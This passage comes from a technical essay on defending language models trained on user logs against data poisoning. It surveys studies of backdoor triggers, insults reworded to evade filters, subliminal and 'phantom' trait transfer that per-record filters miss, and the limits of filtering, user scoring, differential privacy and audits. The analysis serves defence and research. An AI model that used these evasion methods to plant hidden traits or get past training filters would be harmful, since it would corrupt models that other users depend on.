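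When feedback comes as ordinary conversation, the provider must first recognise it. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in them. Only 61% of the messages it marked were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback messages. Newer models would probably do better. Training on noisy feedback can improve a weak model but make a better one worse. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, training Vicuna-7B with KTO on automatically labelled feedback lowered its score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B, which started at −19.0, hardly changed with LMSYS data but rose to 11.7 with WildChat data.

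A provider can also recognise a complaint correctly and apply it too widely. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, and the next person who asks may want meat. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide which complaints and corrections from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model accepted only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions, so the true share may differ somewhat. Even so, a provider that turned every complaint into a general rule would often be wrong.

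Don-Yehiya and colleagues think feedback is much more useful than Liu and colleagues concluded. Liu and colleagues had found that a reward model usually scored answers written from scratch higher than answers revised in light of a user's complaint, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the reward model was a poor judge. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, and asked models to improve them, with and without feedback that explained the error. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, against 86.3% without it, and the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% against 42.7%. Yet a stronger model acting as judge chose Gemini's revisions without feedback more often than those with it (37.8% against 27.2%, with ties for the rest). Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the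 time. This seems to be partly because the judge favoured changes of style over changes of substance.

This is good evidence that an accurate correction helps and that an automated judge can miss the benefit, but much weaker evidence that users' corrections are accurate. In the planted examples, the model that introduced each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always right. The test on 1,000 examples from real conversations was whether the new answer did what the user had asked. If our programmer complained that the target comes first and the model reversed the arguments of `copy_table`, the test would count the error as fixed even if the complaint was wrong. The automatic verdicts on these examples also agreed only weakly with human reviewers' verdicts. The researchers didn't train any model on the feedback.

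### Why more users do not always help

The people in these studies gave honest feedback from ordinary accounts with consistent histories, so a check for malice would flag none of them. A provider that removed every saboteur from its logs would still have the votes that favoured flattery, the good ratings for failed bookings and the complaints about correct code.

Supporters of training on logs argue that individual mistakes average out across many users, which is true of unrelated mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button by accident. Suppose that users vote independently on which of two answers is correct, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. But if the question is misleading and each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 25% of the time with 11 voters and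 2% of the time with 101, so more votes make the provider more certain of the wrong answer.

The number of honest mistakes also grows with the amount of data. An attacker who plants 250 false records about `copy_table` has less effect as honest records about the function accumulate. But if a tenth of all programmers misremember the order of its arguments, roughly a tenth of the claims about that order will be wrong, whether the provider has a thousand records or a million. That share may be too small to reverse the model's answer, but collecting more logs won't reduce it.

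It does decrease when users find out that they were wrong, as they would after a reversed call damaged their own data. This is the best argument for relying on the code programmers keep, as Cursor and Tencent do. That argument doesn't extend to the insecure code that Hillel and colleagues planted. A program that skips the certificate check still runs, so an honest programmer may keep the code for years, and a provider that rewards kept code will count it as a success.

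## What filters, limits and tests can catch

A provider can stop a poisoned record when it chooses what to keep, filters the training data, trains the model, or tests the finished model. If all of these fail, it can still remove the record later and retrain. To compare the defences, suppose an attacker trying to plant a backdoor supplied 250 of a provider's 10 million log records, or 0.0025% of them. That number was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments on initial training.

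### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to limit how many records can come from one account. For InstructGPT, OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts. An attacker who wants to supply 250 records needs two accounts under that limit, but fifty if the limit is five.

A limit on the number of records from each account helps most if accounts are hard to get, for example because the provider checks identities or requires a minimum spend. It also reduces the danger from accounts that many people share. If the limit were five, an online shop with 50,000 shoppers could contribute only five records, so one malicious shopper could no longer supply all 250 poisoned records.

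This protection reduces the amount of data the provider can use. With a limit of five records per account, 10 million records have to come from at least two million accounts, and the provider discards most of what its heaviest users send. Those users may include the few programmers who call `copy_table` every day and would have corrected the model when it reversed the arguments.

### Searching ten million records

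The provider can then run a filter over the records it has kept. Suppose that the filter catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags

$$0.9 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}750 \approx 100{,}223$$

records. Only 225 of these are poisoned, about one in 445, and 25 poisoned records get through.

A person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review the flagged records at one minute each. Discarding them all would take less work and lose only 1% of the provider's honest data. The remaining 25 poisoned records might be too few to do harm, since GPT-3.5 needed between 20 and 90 to learn a simple backdoor, depending on the learning rate. But an attacker who expected this filter could send 2,500 records so that 250 got through. Combined with a limit of five records per account, the filter would force that attacker to use 500 accounts instead of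 50.

The 90% is an average, though, and an attacker can choose records that are more likely to get through. If the 25 that got through share a feature that the filter can't detect, the attacker can send 250 more like them and lose none. False alarms are also spread unevenly. A filter that flags unusual text may discard most of the honest records about an obscure library, which leaves little to outweigh a few false ones.

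### Filters for abusive language

Weeks and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker, those who ignore the filter and those who adapt to it. They applied three defences to their chatbots:

- The first removes toxic exchanges from the training data. The team tried it with its own classifier and with Perspective API, a widely used moderation service.
- The second also checks the trained chatbot's output. It generates 20 possible responses, removes the toxic ones, and falls back on the least toxic if none are left.
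- The third keeps the toxic exchanges but labels them as toxic during training, then asks the finished chatbot for a clean response.

The table shows how often DD-BART, the weaker of the two chatbots, gave a toxic response when attackers had taken part in 30% of conversations. "Reworded" means the attackers had changed their insults to get past a classifier.

| Defence | Abusive message, plain insults | Abusive message, reworded | Message with trigger, plain insults | Message with trigger, reworded |
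|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| Filter the data (own classifier) | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
| Filter the data (Perspective) | 10.9% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% |
| Filter the data and the output | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Label the data | 6.6% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 47.5% |

Every defence nearly eliminated the backdoor when the attack used plain insults. A filter can do this even if it misses some poisoned examples, as long as it catches enough to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. Rewording the insults restored much of the effect, but it also made the attack weaker even without a defence. The reworded attack mostly failed against BlenderBot, where the backdoor worked at most 3.3% of the time with any defence in place.

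These tests favored the defender, because the team had trained its classifier on toxic language similar to the attackers'. A classifier trained only on insults caught 70.1% of the toxic text in the attack on DD-BART, compared with 96.7% for the original classifier. Perspective caught 17.3% at its recommended setting, so the team made it stricter for the test.

### Filters for surprising text

A provider can also look for examples with high training loss. The loss is high when the model gives the training answer a low probability, so wrong labels should stand out.

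Wan and colleagues added 100 wrongly labelled examples about James Bond to a training set and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on it for two passes. They then removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which included half of the poisoned ones. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, compared with 92.8% before filtering, and its accuracy on validation data fell by 3.0%.

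Filtering works well only with a checkpoint from the right point in training. After six passes over the data, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and the provider would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to get rid of half of them. With the model from before this training, the provider would have had to remove 22.4%. A provider that doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it can't easily tell which checkpoint to use.

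Poison was also common in that experiment, at about 2% of the data, so roughly one in six removed examples was poisoned. At the same removal rates, a provider with 10 million records and much rarer poison would discard 630,000 records to remove 125 poisoned ones.

Filtering by loss has another problem with logged responses, which Wan and colleagues didn't test. The model itself generated the false statements in Hillel and colleagues' attack, with a probability near 50%, so their loss wouldn't be high. But an honest programmer's correction of an error that the model makes confidently would have a high loss, and the filter might well remove it.

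### Scoring the people who send records

A provider can learn more from twenty suspicious records from the same person than from one. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether considering each user's records together helps. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers simulated the trolls. The training set had only about 200 messages, around ten per user.

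The best method had four steps:

1. Split the data into parts, and for each part train a classifier on all the others.
2. Use that classifier to predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen, and compare them with the users' labels.
3. Remove every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, remove the individual examples that disagree.

Without any defence, the final classifier had an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious examples cut this to 19%, removing suspicious users cut it to 23%, and doing both cut it to 12%. With perfect knowledge of who had mislabelled what, the error rate would have been 8%. Removing only users worked least well because even trolls label some messages correctly, and losing those labels matters when the dataset is small. The combined method removed 83% of the trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed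 were bad.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that scores each example by

$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g,$$

where $f$ is how probable the classifier considers the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a doubtful label with $f = 0.2$ scores 0.55 if it comes from someone whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.25 if they average 0.3. On messages from a real chatbot, this version found bad messages more accurately than a method that judged each message separately.

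All the user-based methods failed against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and mark them all as safe. The error rate rose from 21% with no defence to 28% with the combined method and 38% with the method that removed only whole users. The comparison in the second step works only if other people have labelled similar messages correctly, and here nobody had. The same problem arises when an attacker supplies most of the records about `copy_table`, because the few honest programmers who contradict those records could look unreliable.

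Scoring users also works only if attackers send poisoned records often. Someone who sends 195 honest records and five poisoned ones disagrees with the classifier on about 2.5% of them, probably less often than an honest but careless user. Fifty such accounts could supply all 250 poisoned records. A limit of five records per account would stop attackers from hiding poisoned records among many honest ones, but would also leave the provider with very little evidence about each user.

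### What Meta learned from BlenderBot 3's users

Meta used this approach on a chatbot it had opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. They trained a reward model on 94,428 votes from the site to predict whether a response is good, and removed the feedback of users who disagreed with its predictions too often.

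| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All users' votes | 80.7% |
| Votes without the unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Paid judgements and the filtered votes | 89.2% |

Removing unreliable users helped by only 1.3 percentage points. Paid judgements worked much better, though there were only 22,928 of them. The comparison somewhat favours the paid judgements, because paid workers also decided what counted as correct in the test.

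The gain may be small partly because most of the bad votes weren't malicious. Paid workers judged that 53.2% of the responses users had flagged as nonsensical were good. They also agreed with most of the thumbs up in adversarial conversations, so people who try to provoke a chatbot may still rate it honestly.

The resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. This is evidence that a provider can learn from the public even when many users are trolls. It doesn't show that the method would stop a targeted attack, because such an attack would barely change these averages.

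### When no single record looks wrong

A filter that reads records one at a time can catch a harmful record only if something in that record looks harmful. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", which starts as the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as one form of covert influence, in which a human reader or a language model acting as judge finds little or no trace of the trait in the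 data.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile because it varied greatly with LoRA settings and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found a much weaker effect between different models, which earlier work had suggested was impossible. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison model, and half of these gained more than 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14% of students did, and half of these gained more than 2.5 points. All the models in the study were small.

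Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models. Part of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared across the whole dataset, which nobody could see by reading one record.

If a provider trains on its own model's logged responses, the teacher (the model that wrote them) and the student (the model being trained) may well share the same base model. Ordinary users don't choose the teacher, but they can give it instructions. A filter can check those instructions for signs of poisoning, so it should run before the provider strips them from the record.

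*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to ordinary questions and answers. They told a model to write short answers with a positive attitude to a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, then removed every answer in which keyword searches or a language model detected that attitude. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, the answer to "Explain what an API is" was "A software intermediary". Models trained on this data still began to name the target as their favourite, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers.

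The paper's main data filters caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they flagged clean data, even when the judge knew the target and how the attack worked. The same filters caught every example of a cruder attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Having another model rewrite each answer worked better. The paper calls the reductions in the attack's success marginal, but for GPT-4.1 mini with Reagan as the target, rewriting lowered the success rate from 78% to 24%.

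An ordinary user would struggle to carry out this attack, because in the main experiments all of the training data was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number, so 250 poisoned records among 10 million would probably do nothing. Attackers seem to face a trade-off, because a conspicuous trigger needs few examples but is easy to search for, while a hidden attitude is hard to find but needs a large share of the data. The backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted with lists of numbers is a partial exception, since it needed only about 500 poisoned lists. A plain false statement about `copy_table` avoids the trade-off in another way, because only someone who knows the library would see that it's wrong.

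### Keeping the prompt and replacing the rest

A provider can discard all logged responses, votes and follow-up messages instead of looking for bad ones, and get its answers elsewhere. This stops the attack by Hillel and colleagues, which depends on the user's vote. It also removes any hidden signal in the logged responses, although the model that writes the new answers may introduce its own traits.

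The prompts can still do some harm. Wan and colleagues showed this with correctly labelled texts, and Chen and colleagues showed it with prompts that exploited a reward model's mistakes. The provider also has to pay for good answers. In Meta's project, three paid workers judged each message, so 22,928 judgements took almost 69,000 individual ratings. Having another rater veto the users' votes is a cheaper compromise, but the rater has to recognise what the users missed.

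The larger drawback of keeping only prompts is losing the information that made the logs attractive. The provider learns what people ask about, but not which suggestions they deleted or what they corrected.

### Limiting how much the model learns

If poison reaches the training data, a provider can still weaken its effect by changing how it trains the model. Wan and colleagues' attack was much weaker after two passes over the data than after ten, but stopping that early lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth instead reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%.

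Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit. Researchers developed it to keep a model from revealing what any one person contributed, which requires that no one person can change the model much. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one user's records, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. Training is differentially private for users if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

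$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which this example treats as zero. Suppose that $S$ contains all the models that reverse the arguments of `copy_table`, and that training on data from honest users would produce such a model 1% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a single malicious user can raise this to at most 2.7%. With $k$ malicious users the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so two can raise it to at most 7.4%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

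*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to give every user the same protection regardless of how many records they contribute. One computes the combined effect of each user's records on the weights, caps it, and adds random noise. The other, group privacy, derives each user's limit from a limit on the effect of each record. If the limit per record is $\varepsilon_r$ and a user can contribute $m$ records, the user's limit is $m\varepsilon_r$. To keep the user's limit at 1, a provider that accepts 200 records per account needs $\varepsilon_r = 0.005$, while one that accepts five can use 0.2 and needs much less noise.

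Differential privacy's guarantee covers the worst possible attack, and real attacks may do less damage. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) reports that its attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. But tests on backdoors have had mixed results. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews an early experiment in which differential privacy gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but was unpromising against backdoors. It also reviews a study that concluded that differential privacy can't serve as a defence by itself.

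Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, ran a more recent test on a language model with 3 billion parameters that classified short texts as positive or negative. When few examples were poisoned, private training suppressed a backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. The protection weakened as more examples were poisoned. The test limited the influence of each record, so it doesn't show how well a limit per user would work or how much it would reduce accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be smaller, as *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on several classification tasks.

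The noise also hides honest contributions. If only one programmer has corrected the model about `copy_table`, private training limits that correction as strictly as it would a false one. A provider therefore can't guarantee that any single user has almost no influence and also let one user's correction fix a mistake for everyone.

### Tests before release

Routine tests of a new checkpoint are unlikely to reveal a narrow error or a backdoor. If a share $s$ of possible prompts would reveal the problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ random tests does so is

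$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If one prompt in a million concerns `copy_table`, a set of 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a project name that the attacker invented, that share is practically zero, and more tests of the same kind won't help. OWASP recommends deliberately attacking the model as well.

Draganov and colleagues audited their own poisoned models. They first used Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another and a third judges the conversation, but its scores barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge flagged something as off in every evaluation of the poisoned models whose planted attitude needed no trigger, but also in 30% of the clean model's evaluations. The questions worked much less well on models that showed the attitude only after a mention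 of Reagan.

A test can also miss a problem by accident if it leaves out the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard system prompt that named the model Qwen. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when the test included that prompt, but in at most 13.1% when it didn't, close to the 8.9% for a model without this training. The system prompt had unintentionally become a trigger. A provider should therefore test a model with the same instructions it will have in the product.

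Draganov and colleagues also suggest looking inside the model, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This might reveal a change without anyone having to guess the trigger, but they didn't test it against their attack.

### Removing a source afterwards

To undo an attack after release, a provider must know which records to remove and which checkpoints were trained on them. OWASP therefore recommends recording where data came from and how it was changed, and keeping versions of each dataset, but it doesn't report any tests of these practices.

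The more often a company trains on user logs, the more it has to repair after an attack. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours and took 30 days to learn that someone was using a customer's stolen key to poison its data, it would have built up to 144 checkpoints on that data. The poisoned models would also have written responses that were logged under honest users' names, and removing the thief's records wouldn't remove those. Some would visibly contain the planted error, and the work on subliminal learning suggests that others might pass on a trait to later models without any visible sign of it.

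OWASP also suggests keeping information from users in a separate database that the model can search, so a provider can change it without retraining. If a user's false claim about `copy_table` were stored there, deleting one entry would remove it. Until then, the claim could mislead everyone whose question retrieved it. A database of facts also can't replace what a model learns from thousands of accepted and rejected edits.

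### What providers say they do

Meta is the most explicit about defending against malicious users. It removed unreliable users' feedback, paid people to judge messages, and ran a safety classifier on BlenderBot's output. OpenAI's removal of near-duplicates, Tencent's filter for malicious code and Cursor's evaluation of each checkpoint could also stop some poisoned records.

Companies may keep other defences secret, with good reason, since an attacker who knows a filter can practise against it. But none of these published descriptions gives the share of planted records that the measures would catch. A provider could measure this by submitting a few hundred harmless test records, such as false claims about a function that doesn't exist, through ordinary user accounts. It could then count how many reached the training set and ask an unreleased checkpoint about the function.
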